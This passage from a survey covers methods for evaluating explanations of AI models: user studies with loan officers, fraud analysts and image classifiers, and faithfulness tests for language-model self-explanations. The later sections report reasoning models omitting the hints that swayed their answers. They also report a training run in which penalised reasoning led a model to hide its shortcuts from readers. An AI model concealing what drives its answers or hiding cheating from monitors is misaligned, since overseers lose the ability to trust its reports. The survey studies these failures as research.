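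They propose that developers disclose more. A lender could state that its model is a tree with at most four levels, or guarantee a limit on how fast the explanation changes near the applicant. Suppose the gradient for one feature is 1 and the lender guarantees that it changes by no more than 1 per unit within a distance of 0.5. The gradient then stays at 0.5 or above in that range, so increasing the feature by up to 0.5 always raises the output. The stability scores in benchmarks cannot replace such a guarantee, because they come from a limited search that may miss the largest change. Günther and colleagues doubt that explanations without this extra information could satisfy Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions.

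### When equally good models disagree

Simplicity doesn't remove every conflict. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) presents a computer-checked proof about features that are strongly correlated, such as having a job and owning a car. If two equally good models rely on different features, a faithful ranking puts the job first for one model and the car first for the other. A stable ranking, in this paper's sense, would be the same for both models and so wrong about one of them. The only other option is to leave the two features unranked, which makes the ranking incomplete. ("Complete" here means that every pair of features has an order, not that attributions add up to the change in output.)

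The paper recommends averaging attributions over many models, which lets correlated features tie. This suits a researcher who wants to know which features matter for predicting default. It is less suitable for a refused applicant, because only one of the models made the decision, and the average may credit a feature that model never used.

Retraining a model of the same type may not reveal the conflict. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found that models of the same type trained on the same data gave perfectly correlated attributions, except for neural networks, whose attributions varied somewhat. Equally accurate models of different types often disagreed. The paper's theorem attributes this gap between types to interactions between features, which a tree can represent but a linear model cannot. The theorem assumes that such interactions exist. The paper measures them on its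 datasets but does not prove how large they are in general. A lender that replaces a linear model with an equally accurate tree may therefore give applicants different reasons for the same refusals, even if it keeps the same explainer.

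## Experiments with people

The theorems concern what anyone could infer from an explanation. We need experiments to find out what loan officers or applicants actually infer, and most papers on explainers don't include one. The experiments measure different outcomes, and an explanation can improve one while making another worse.

### Four outcomes that can diverge

In forward simulation, participants predict the model's output. In error detection, they judge whether an output is right. Joint accuracy is the share of decisions a person gets right with the model's help. Questionnaires measure participants' stated trust and satisfaction.

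Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 loan applicants, and an officer accepts or overrules each output. Without explanations, the officer accepts 70 of the 80 right outputs and overrules 10 of the 20 wrong ones, which makes 70 + 10 = 80 correct decisions. With explanations that make every output sound convincing, the officer accepts 78 of the right outputs and overrules 3 of the wrong ones, which makes 78 + 3 = 81. Joint accuracy rises by one percentage point, and stated trust probably rises too, but the officer catches 7 fewer of the model's mistakes.

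People can also get better at forward simulation without making better decisions. A loan officer who learns that the model refuses everyone without a car can predict every output, but still doesn't know which applicants would have repaid. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which performance on forward simulation did not predict whether explanations helped people with the real task.

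Forward simulation may not measure understanding if participants can see the explanation while they predict. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting a model's output. Those who saw attributions all added up the bars on each side, looking mostly at the longest ones. Shapley values sum to the model's output minus its average, so someone can get the answer this way without knowing anything about how the model treats the features.

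### Predicting outputs for text and tables

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed their forward simulation test to prevent this. Students first studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new cases. They then saw the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the new cases again, which had no explanations in either round. The model was wrong on half of the new cases, so students couldn't do well by guessing the true label. In a second test, counterfactual simulation, students saw an input with its output and explanation, and predicted the output for an altered version of that input.

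Hase and Bansal tested LIME, Anchors, a series of edits that flips the output, a prototype method and a combination of all four. The prototype method is itself a model that classifies each input by its similarity to a known example. The study covered film reviews and the adult income data, with 2,166 predictions from 39 sessions. Before seeing explanations, students predicted correctly 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on income.

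Only two gains were statistically significant. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 20. The prototype method raised accuracy in counterfactual simulation by 10 points, with an interval from 1 to 18. There were twenty estimates, so we would expect about one to be significant by chance even if no method worked. Students always did the round without explanations first, so practice could account for part of any gain. The intervals are wide, so the other methods may have helped too.

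A correct explanation can fail to show what the model will do when the input changes. For one review that the model rated positive, Anchors gave the word "bittersweet" as enough to guarantee that rating. The altered review said "teary" instead, so the rule no longer applied and gave no information about the new rating, which was negative. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 responses to this item were correct.

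Students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for the output. For both kinds of data, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy somewhere between −3 and +5 points, so the ratings were poor predictors of which explanations helped. The combined explanations were among the highest rated but produced no clear gain in accuracy.

### Finding an image classifier's mistakes

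In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay people whether an image network had labelled each picture correctly. Everyone saw the network's label and confidence. Some also saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM or Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best preserve the network's confidence. Others saw the three most similar training images with the same label. A control group saw heatmaps from an object detector that doesn't use the network.

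| What participants saw besides the label and confidence | Correct answers, ImageNet | Correct answers, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Object detector's heatmap | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Similar images helped on ImageNet, where participants could see that a bird looked nothing like the others with its label. On dog breeds, which most people cannot tell apart, similar images and Extremal Perturbation both made participants significantly worse. About two thirds of the pictures had a wrong label, some because the researchers had altered them to fool the network. A participant who always answered "wrong" would therefore have scored about 67%, which is higher than any group's score on the dogs.

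The results change when Nguyen and colleagues drop the altered images and weight the rest by how often each kind occurs in practice. On ImageNet, people who saw only the label and confidence then reached 84.8%, and those with heatmaps reached up to 88.8%. But the object detector's heatmaps helped by a similar amount, so much of the gain may come from drawing attention to the object rather than from information about the network.

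In a small follow-up with 11 machine-learning researchers, similar images also did better than Grad-CAM, by 76.7% to 68.0%. Each group had only five or six people, so the result mainly suggests that heatmaps are not clearly better even for experts.

*HIVE* (2021) presents a testing framework of the same name and reports experiments with nearly 1,000 participants on four visual methods: Grad-CAM, BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. Explanations led people to trust the model's predictions even when these were wrong, and did not help them tell right predictions from wrong ones. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the framework for having people rate vague qualities on fine scales, which gives unreliable answers. It also criticises the questions about prototype methods for leaving out how strongly each prototype matched the image, which the model uses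 to classify the image. Poor results for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree may therefore partly reflect how *HIVE* presents them.

### Metric scores and usefulness

Researchers could often skip these experiments if benchmark scores predicted how much an explanation helps people. Nguyen and colleagues compared three common heatmap scores, all based on overlap with a box that people had drawn around the object, with participants' accuracy on the same images. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet and between −0.12 and 0.07 in every other case. These scores measure plausibility, so the result isn't evidence against faithfulness metrics. The comparison also covered only images with correct labels, so it doesn't show whether a well-placed heatmap helps people catch mistakes.

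In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested a faithfulness metric. They recruited 1,150 people online for a forward simulation experiment with six explainers and three tasks. In each of three rounds, participants saw five images with the network's outputs and heatmaps from one explainer, then predicted the outputs for seven new images without heatmaps. A control group learned without explanations. An explainer's usefulness is the accuracy of people trained with it divided by the control group's accuracy.

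In the first task, a network distinguished huskies from wolves largely by the background. People trained with Grad-CAM predicted its outputs correctly 82% of the time, compared with 62% for people trained without explanations. In the second, a network sorted leaves from two plant families that look very similar to a layperson. People trained with plain gradients did best, at 85% compared with 75% without explanations, although gradients had been among the least useful methods in the first task. In the third, a network often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and none of the six explanation methods helped.

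Colin and colleagues scored the same explainers with deletion, the removal test described earlier. Explainers that scored as more faithful were no more useful, and if anything slightly less useful. On the two tasks where explanations helped, some of the least useful explainers had the best deletion scores. Deletion has biases, so this result may reflect a failure of the metric rather than evidence that faithfulness doesn't matter.

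They suggest that heatmaps failed on the foxes because a heatmap shows which parts of an image the network uses but not what matters about those parts. Highlighting a fox's ears doesn't help someone who can't tell which property of the ears matters. This explanation is supported by their finding that the regions highlighted for the two classes looked most alike in the fox task. But there were only three tasks, so anything else that sets the foxes apart would fit the results equally well.

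Comparing real explainers cannot isolate the effect of faithfulness, because a Grad-CAM heatmap and a gradient map also differ in smoothness and complexity. Other researchers have controlled correctness directly by showing some people explanations that were plainly wrong. Morrison and colleagues found that these explanations made people, especially non-experts, worse at identifying birds. But people can often see that an explanation of a bird is nonsense, while an explainer's errors are usually less obvious.

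### Heatmaps that are wrong by a known amount

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the correctness of explanations in steps, using data where common sense would not help. Each input was a wavy line of 200 points, to which the researchers added a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) 30 points wide, among random ups and downs of similar size. A heatmap marked the location of the added shape but did not show whether it was a peak or a valley.

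Baer and colleagues defined the "AI" as a rule that always gave the right class and drew the heatmaps themselves, adding some noise to make them look realistic, so the study involved no model or explainer. To make a heatmap 85%, 70% or 55% correct, they slid the highlighted block sideways until only that share of it covered the peak or valley. The heatmaps otherwise looked the same in every group.

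Each of the 200 participants saw heatmaps of only one quality. They predicted the class for 20 lines with feedback, then for another 20 without. The heatmap stayed visible throughout but, unlike a set of attributions, could not reveal the answer.

| Correctness of heatmap | Participants | Mean accuracy in the test | Participants who could state the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 14 |
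| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 2 |

There is strong evidence that accuracy was lower at 70% and at 55% than at 100%, and lower at 70% than at 85%. The difference between 100% and 85% is inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 2. Baer and colleagues found no significant drop between 70% and 55%, and could rule out one as large as 10 points.

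They interpret this as a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which further errors make little difference. But guessing gives 0.50, so accuracy at 70% could hardly fall further. A steady decline that stops at chance would produce much the same results.

A heatmap covering 70% of the right place was nearly useless, possibly because sliding the block moves the highlight off the most informative part of the shape. A block shifted to the right of a peak covers a falling line, as does a block shifted to the left of a valley, so with enough of a shift, a highlighted falling line could belong to either class. An explainer with other kinds of errors, such as faint highlights scattered elsewhere, might do less harm at the same percentage. For the same reason, readers can't treat these percentages as scores on a removal test.

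Even fully correct heatmaps helped only some people. Of the 51 participants who saw them, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, while many of the others stayed near chance. Only 12 of those 23 could state the rule. Nine described a wrong one, such as the overall trend, and two reported no pattern. Some of these 11 may have learned to recognise the right shapes without being able to describe them.

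Participants' ratings of the explanations correlated only weakly with their accuracy, at most 0.24 on average. The correlations were 0.28 to 0.43 with fully correct heatmaps and mostly close to zero otherwise. In the group with 55% correct heatmaps, 37% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group did barely better than guessing. Every group received some explanation, so the experiment did not test whether a bad heatmap is worse than none.

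### Rules or weights

An explanation's format also matters. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) compared small decision trees with lists of weights, where each weight is multiplied by a feature's value and the results are added up. Both formats described a neural network's overall behaviour rather than a single output. The 340 participants simulated a network that rated wines or one that classified mushrooms, sometimes with the explanation on the screen and sometimes from memory. Some saw a mixture of the two formats.

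Participants given rules did much better at forward simulation when they could see the rules. Their accuracy was 79% with the tree visible and 64% without it on the mushroom dataset, and 75% and 64% on the wine dataset. Visibility made no significant difference for participants given weights. On wine, participants working from memory were more accurate with weights than with rules (72% versus 64%). On mushrooms, participants who could see the explanation were more accurate with rules than with weights (79% versus 66%). Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that weights suit the wine data because its features act more linearly. But the mushroom tree was also slightly smaller, and two datasets aren't enough to tell whether linearity or tree size explains the results.

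Counterfactual simulation, in which participants had to change one feature to flip the network's output, was harder. On wine, they succeeded 44% of the time with weights and 27% with rules, while on mushrooms the formats did not differ significantly. The tree may have misled people on wine because its high fidelity on existing wines did not extend to altered ones. The researchers had chosen cases so that each explanation agreed with the network 90% of the time, but their simulations of users suggest that crossing one of the tree's thresholds often failed to change the network's output.

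These results describe people who could already read the explanations, because another 300 recruits failed the comprehension questions and never took part.

### Fraud analysts at work

The experiments closest to real use involve three professional fraud analysts, who review online purchases that a retailer's model flags as doubtful. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) gave them the transaction data alone, then the data with the model's risk score, and finally both with an explanation listing six features. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, an attribution method for models built from decision trees.

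The analysts were most accurate with the data alone. The score made them faster but less accurate, and explanations seemed to recover much of the lost accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues call that recovery statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues report that it was not.

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts under more realistic conditions. They kept the real share of fraudulent transactions, 15%, whereas Jesus and colleagues had raised it to half. They also let analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, as they do at work. They used 500 transactions for each condition instead of 200 or 300, and added two placebo explanations, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

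The new study also replaced accuracy with the share of possible revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions. A missed fraud costs three times the value of the transaction, and a wrongly blocked purchase costs 0.8 times its value. A legitimate purchase is worth four times its value, because a satisfied customer is likely to return. If 15 of 100 transactions of $100 each are fraudulent, the possible revenue is 85 × $400 = $34,000. An analyst who makes ten errors is 90% accurate whatever the errors are, but loses $3,000 (8.8%) if they are all missed frauds and $800 (2.4%) if they are all blocked legitimate purchases.

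| What analysts saw | Accuracy, first study | First study, recalculated for 15% fraud | Accuracy, second study | Revenue lost, second study | Seconds per decision, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 77.0% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 72.1% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 79.5% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 78.1% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 |
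| With LIME | 58.6% | 80.5% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 |
| With random features | – | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 |
| With irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 |

In the second study, no explanation significantly reduced the revenue lost or improved accuracy compared with the score alone, and the placebos did about as well as the real explainers. SHAP and TreeInterpreter made analysts significantly slower.

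Changing only the share of fraud reorders the first study's results. The third column takes the rates at which analysts in that study caught fraud and blocked good customers, and applies them to a sample with 15% fraud. The data-only condition drops from first place to fourth, behind all three explainers, because analysts with explanations blocked fewer good customers, who make up most of a realistic sample. The recalculation does not explain why the score lowered accuracy in the first study and raised it in the second, and too many other things changed between the studies to identify the cause.

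Accuracy is also a poor target when fraud is rare. Approving every transaction would be 85% accurate, which is better than any condition in the second study. LIME had the highest accuracy in that study but also the highest loss of revenue, though its loss did not differ significantly from those of the other conditions.

Amarasinghe and colleagues add an assumed 600 seconds for each case passed to a senior colleague, and the share of such cases fell from 5.9% to 2.2% once analysts saw the score. If the reported averages include this penalty, as they seem to, the drop accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved.

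The analysts said they were sure of their decision 24% of the time with the score alone and 36% with LIME, but they passed on about as many cases as before. They rated the placebos much lower than the real explanations, so they could tell something was wrong with them, but this made no clear difference to their decisions. LIME was the least popular explainer in the first study but had the highest ratings for information quality in the second.

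These results come from only three analysts. Each condition in the second study had only about 75 fraudulent transactions, too few to detect even a ten-point change in the share of fraud caught. The analysts went through the conditions in a fixed order, with SHAP as the first explainer and the placebos last. Unfamiliarity may explain some of their slowness with SHAP, and by the end they may have learned to ignore explanations. The study therefore gives no reason to expect these explainers to help in this job, but it cannot rule out a moderate benefit.

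### Explanations compared with the prediction alone

Many reports of successful explanations don't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction it accompanies. Amarasinghe and colleagues give the example of five anaesthetists who predicted dangerously low blood oxygen during surgery. They did better with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations than with their own judgement, but nobody tested them with the predictions alone, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

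*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) cites a meta-analysis that found a significant positive effect of explanations on users' performance, and adds that the effect seems to depend on the task, the kind of explanation and the users' expertise. Such an average shows the value of the explanations themselves only if the comparison groups also saw the model's predictions. The paper also cites experiments by Senoner and colleagues in which heatmaps improved experts' performance at finding manufacturing defects and reading medical images. A list of six features may be less useful to a fraud analyst than a mark on an X-ray is to a doctor, who can inspect the marked area.

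Truss and colleagues showed 128 people the charts that explainers produce, with and without a written commentary from a language model. The commentary raised self-rated understanding by 0.35 points and trust by 0.26 on five-point scales. Truss and colleagues did not test whether participants understood the models any better. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, such ratings were barely related to accuracy unless the explanations were fully correct.

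### What people can show that formulas cannot, and the reverse

A metric based on overlap with the right region would give a near-perfect score to Baer and colleagues' fully correct heatmaps. Only an experiment with people could show that 28 of the 51 participants who saw them got fewer than 16 of 20 predictions right, or that six described the highlighting without mentioning the line beneath it. Formulas also don't measure how long people spend reading an explanation, and in the second fraud study the explainers' clearest effect was on that time.

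Formulas are much better than experiments with people at detecting small differences between explainers. Baer and colleagues calculated that 50 people per group would usually be enough to detect a difference of 8.6 points. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting a difference of 2 points would take about 925 people per group. A benchmark can run a formula on thousands of inputs overnight and detect differences that no affordable experiment could, though differences that small may not matter to users.

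Experiments with people also cannot establish faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary explainer, which highlights words at random, would do very well in a test of joint accuracy. But it would probably fail a removal test, because deleting random words seldom changes the output much more than deleting other words.

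## Evaluating the explanations that language models write

A removal test needs a list of features to delete, but a language model usually explains its answer in a paragraph, which has no feature scores to rank. Language models learn from human writing, so their explanations tend to give reasons a person would give, whether or not those reasons influenced the answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* adds that gradient-based checks are nearly impossible because of the models' size and the secrecy around many of them. Most tests therefore change the prompt and compare the model's outputs.

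A language model may explain an answer after giving it, or write out its reasoning beforehand in a chain of thought. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought, or "thinking" text, and then a separate answer for the user.

To illustrate the tests, suppose a model is asked, "An applicant with a steady job and no savings wants to borrow 10,000. Approve or refuse?" and it answers, "Approve, because a steady job makes repayment likely."

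### Adding a word

Atanasova and colleagues proposed a test in 2023 that inserts a word into the model's input and checks whether the answer changes. Suppose the model approves an applicant, but when we write "a divorced applicant" instead, it answers, "Refuse, because the applicant has no savings." The new word changed the answer but the explanation doesn't mention it, so the test counts the explanation as unfaithful.

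*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) repeats a caveat from the test's inventors that the word "divorced" may have shifted the model's attention to the missing savings, in which case the explanation is at least partly right. The test must also recognise "marital status" as a mention of "divorced".

An explanation that repeats the whole prompt would always pass the test, so a later version also counts mentions of insertions that did not change the answer. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes this version with two yes-or-no variables, influence (whether the insertion changed the answer) and mention (whether the explanation cites it). The score is the correlation between them across a dataset. Suppose 20 of 100 insertions change the answer, and the model mentions 15 of those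 20 but also 20 of the other 80. The correlation is then 0.42. If the model mentions every insertion, mention never varies, so there is no correlation.

### Changing a whole concept

A random word seldom matters much, and explanations usually refer to broader ideas, such as a person's age. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) therefore change one concept at a time in *Walk the Talk?*. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job, and picked the woman in 74 of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it picked the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

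In the full method, a second language model lists the concepts in each question and writes versions with one concept removed or replaced. The researchers collect 50 responses to each version. A concept's causal effect is the average of

D_KL(P(answer | altered question) ‖ P(answer | original question)),

where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If removing the steady job lowers the chance of approval from 90% to 50%, the effect is 0.51. If the chance stays at 90%, the effect is 0. The researchers also record how often the explanations present each concept as a reason. Faithfulness is the correlation between these two quantities across concepts, and a statistical model pools information between questions because each question has only a few concepts.

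The table gives the scores of three models that are now several generations old, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Questions about social bias | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The weakest model scored highest on both sets, but with 30 questions in each set, the intervals overlap too much to support a ranking. The individual cases are more informative. One question describes a rich man checking an oven and a low-income man asking for help with measurements, and asks who is generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this was undetermined and cited the ambiguity in its explanations. When the researchers removed the men's wealth from the question, it often chose the man who had asked for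 help. Wealth had by far the largest effect, 0.64, but GPT-4o never mentioned it in its explanations. Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training had taught the model to avoid such questions when they involve a social group.

The scores for single questions are less reliable. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all three concepts in this question had an effect of 0.03, so there was almost no variation to correlate. Its score of 0.45 must come largely from pooling with other questions. Changing one concept at a time can also miss concepts that substitute for each other, like the two missed payments in the loan example.

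### Adding a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced a test in 2023 that adds a hint pointing to a particular answer. We could end the loan prompt with "I think the answer is refuse." If the model switches to "refuse" and its explanation cites only the missing savings, the explanation has left out the hint that changed the answer. The score is the share of switches to the hinted answer in which the explanation mentions the hint.

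Anthropic applied this kind of test to reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), the models often left the hint out of their reasoning, mentioning it in as few as 25% of cases.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* compares the thinking text with the answer in 12 newer open-weight models. It covers 10,506 cases in which a model followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them, the hint came up in the thinking but not in the answer, and in 11.8% it came up in neither. The hint was therefore missing from the answer in about two thirds of the cases. These figures come from a search for words related to the hint, and a model can repeat such words without treating the hint as a reason. They aren't comparable with Anthropic's 25%.

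Models can acknowledge hints far more often in their thinking than in their answers. In *Lie to Me* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its thinking texts and in none of its answers. But the overall faithfulness rate depends heavily on the method used to identify acknowledgements. It was 69.7% with a language model as judge and 82.6% with a combination of keyword rules and a smaller model. For sycophancy hints, which appeal to the user's opinion, the two methods differed by 43 points. The paper also concludes that models acknowledge social pressure less often than hints that involve breaking rules, but the size of that difference is uncertain because it also depends on the method.

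Parcalabescu and Frank object that we shouldn't expect a model to mention a cue it has not recognised. The model may not be hiding anything, but its explanation still omits what changed the answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, raise the more practical problem that better models are harder to sway with hints, which leaves fewer cases to score. They quote Anthropic's 2025 admission that it had no viable dedicated evaluation of reasoning faithfulness for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 10,506 cases show, however, that hints still worked on open-weight models in 2026.

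### Training that changes what the model writes

Training can also make written reasoning less informative. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). A small training run, not part of any production model, penalized the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was cheating less. In a comparable run where training no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

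*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* instead rewards the model for mentioning an inserted word if and only if the word changed the answer. This is the right behaviour to reward, but a model could learn it only for inserted words. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that gains on one faithfulness metric may not carry over to others. Developers who train on one test would therefore need a different test to find out whether the explanations had improved.

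### Predicting answers to related questions

If the model approves a loan "because a steady job makes repayment likely", we would expect it to approve a similar applicant with a steady job who wants 11,000. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tests whether such expectations hold, a property it calls counterfactual simulatability. The test is a form of forward simulation in which people predict the model's answers to new questions written to suit the explanation. For example, GPT-4 said that a BLT, a bacon sandwich, is hard to get in Casablanca because people there don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 said that pork belly is not hard to find.

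Language models wrote up to ten related questions for each explanation, and people decided which answer, if any, the explanation implied to each one. Precision is the share of implied answers that match the model's actual answers. If an explanation implies answers to eight questions and six match, its precision is 75%. Generality is one minus the average similarity between the questions with implied answers, so an explanation that covers more varied questions scores higher.

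On yes-or-no general-knowledge questions, average precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. Reasoning written before the answer was no more precise overall than explanations written after it. As a control, the researchers made models justify the answer they had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the metric depends on what an explanation contains. Precision was almost uncorrelated with people's plausibility ratings (0.01), although the raters agreed with each other moderately well (0.39).

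Some of this precision may not come from the explanations, because people can often guess the answer to a yes-or-no question without an explanation. Some questions also test knowledge the explanation never mentioned. In an example that Mayne and colleagues take from the paper, a model's explanation is that a hummingbird weighs 2 grams and a pea weighs 1 gram, so the hummingbird is heavier. The related question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, and predicting the answer also requires knowing what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

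### A benchmark of 18 models

Mayne and colleagues address both problems. They turned seven tabular datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, into questions with two possible answers. Each related question describes another record from the same dataset that differs in at most two features, so it is realistic and close to the original. Five language models predict the tested model's answer to the related question, first without its explanation and then with it. The score, normalised simulatability gain, is

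(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, they remove a third of the errors and the score is 33%.

Across 7,000 pairs of questions, all 18 models had positive scores, from 11.0% to 36.5%. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all of which now have successors. Larger models scored higher within the Qwen 3 family, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend. Scores averaged 6.0% on the moral dilemmas and 42.8% on diabetes.

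Between 6% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car continue and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. With the genders swapped, it chose to swerve, so four men died in both cases.

A positive score doesn't prove that an explanation describes the model that wrote it, because any sensible account of heart disease might help the predictors. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer.

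| Family | Score with own explanations | Score with another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

Models' own explanations did better than those borrowed from other models in every family, and the 95% intervals for the differences all exclude zero. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the borrowed explanations achieved roughly nine tenths of the score, even though the models that wrote them had no information about how the tested model reached its answer. Most of the gain therefore reflects how a competent model would decide such cases, and only 2 to 4 points are specific to the tested model.

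This advantage of a few points still matters to the dispute about whether models can explain themselves at all. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that genuine introspection is unlikely, because a model generates its explanation the same way it generates its answer and has no information about how it produced that answer. Models' access to their own reasoning text could account for some of the advantage, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't write such text, also had an advantage.

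Other researchers have begun using the same before-and-after design. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), both people and language models make the predictions, and Mayne and colleagues describe the results as positive. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares a model's own reasons with attributions put into words, which would show whether the explainers in the earlier benchmarks do any better.

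### Comparing what drives the answer and the explanation

Parcalabescu and Frank's metric, CC-SHAP, needs no altered questions or predictions. It uses Shapley values to measure how much each word or word fragment of the prompt contributed to the answer, and then how much each contributed to the explanation. The contributions φⱼ become ratios,

rⱼ = φⱼ / Σ|φᵢ|,

and the ratios for an explanation are averages over all the words in it. The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when they are proportional and can fall to −1.

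Suppose the ratios for "steady job", "no savings" and "divorced" are (0.2, 0.1, 0.7) for the answer and (0.6, 0.4, 0) for the explanation. The score is 0.30, because the answer depends mostly on a word that hardly affects the explanation. But a faithful explanation could also lose points. If the model wrote that it refused because of the divorce and that the job and savings made no difference, "steady job" and "no savings" would contribute to the explanation but not to the answer.

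Parcalabescu and Frank applied CC-SHAP and seven existing tests to 11 open models, all now old, on five tasks with 100 examples each. Lanham and colleagues designed four of the tests in 2023. Each of the four changes a chain of thought, by cutting it short, adding a mistake, replacing it with dots or rewording it, and then has the model answer again. The answer should depend on a faithful chain of thought, so it should change in the first three cases but stay the same after rewording.

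Results varied widely between tests. On the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, 1% to 58% of Llama 2 7B's explanations passed the tests of reasoning written before the answer, depending on the test, and 65% passed the inserted-word test. GPT-2 passed 100% of the time on hints and rewording, and 0% of the time on the other three kinds of damage. Its answers hardly ever changed, which counts as faithful in some tests and unfaithful in others.

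### Consistency without faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that all these tests, including their own, measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. A model could produce its answers by one internal process and its explanations by another, and the two could still agree. They regard consistency as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, and think a real test would have to examine the model's internals.

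Their objection is strongest for a single match, such as one mention of an inserted word. It is weaker when an explanation correctly predicts many varied answers, because a wrong account of the model would have to predict correctly by luck many times. This does not settle the dispute between Nauta and colleagues and Dembinsky and colleagues over models that behave identically but work differently inside.

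*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) uses consistency checks explicitly as a substitute for inspecting a model's internals, which outsiders often can't do. For example, a model might rewrite an input so that its own answer should change, and the researchers can then check whether the answer changes. Faithfulness varied with the model, the task and the kind of explanation, so a good result for one kind is no reason to trust the others.

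*From Plausible to Actionable* considers existing faithfulness tests unsuitable for models' explanations of themselves. One difficulty is that asking a model for an explanation can make its answers worse, so it may explain an answer it would not otherwise have given.

### Models whose reasons are known

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, test these metrics on pairs of models that give the same answer for different, known reasons. For example, they make one model treat Berlin as the capital of France and another treat London as the capital. Both should answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital, but the explanation "because Berlin is the capital" is faithful only to the first model. A metric's causal diagnosticity is the share of such pairs in which it scores the faithful explanation strictly higher than the unfaithful one.

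They ran seven metrics on two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The table shows five of the metrics. For CC-SHAP, it shows the version for reasoning written before the answer.

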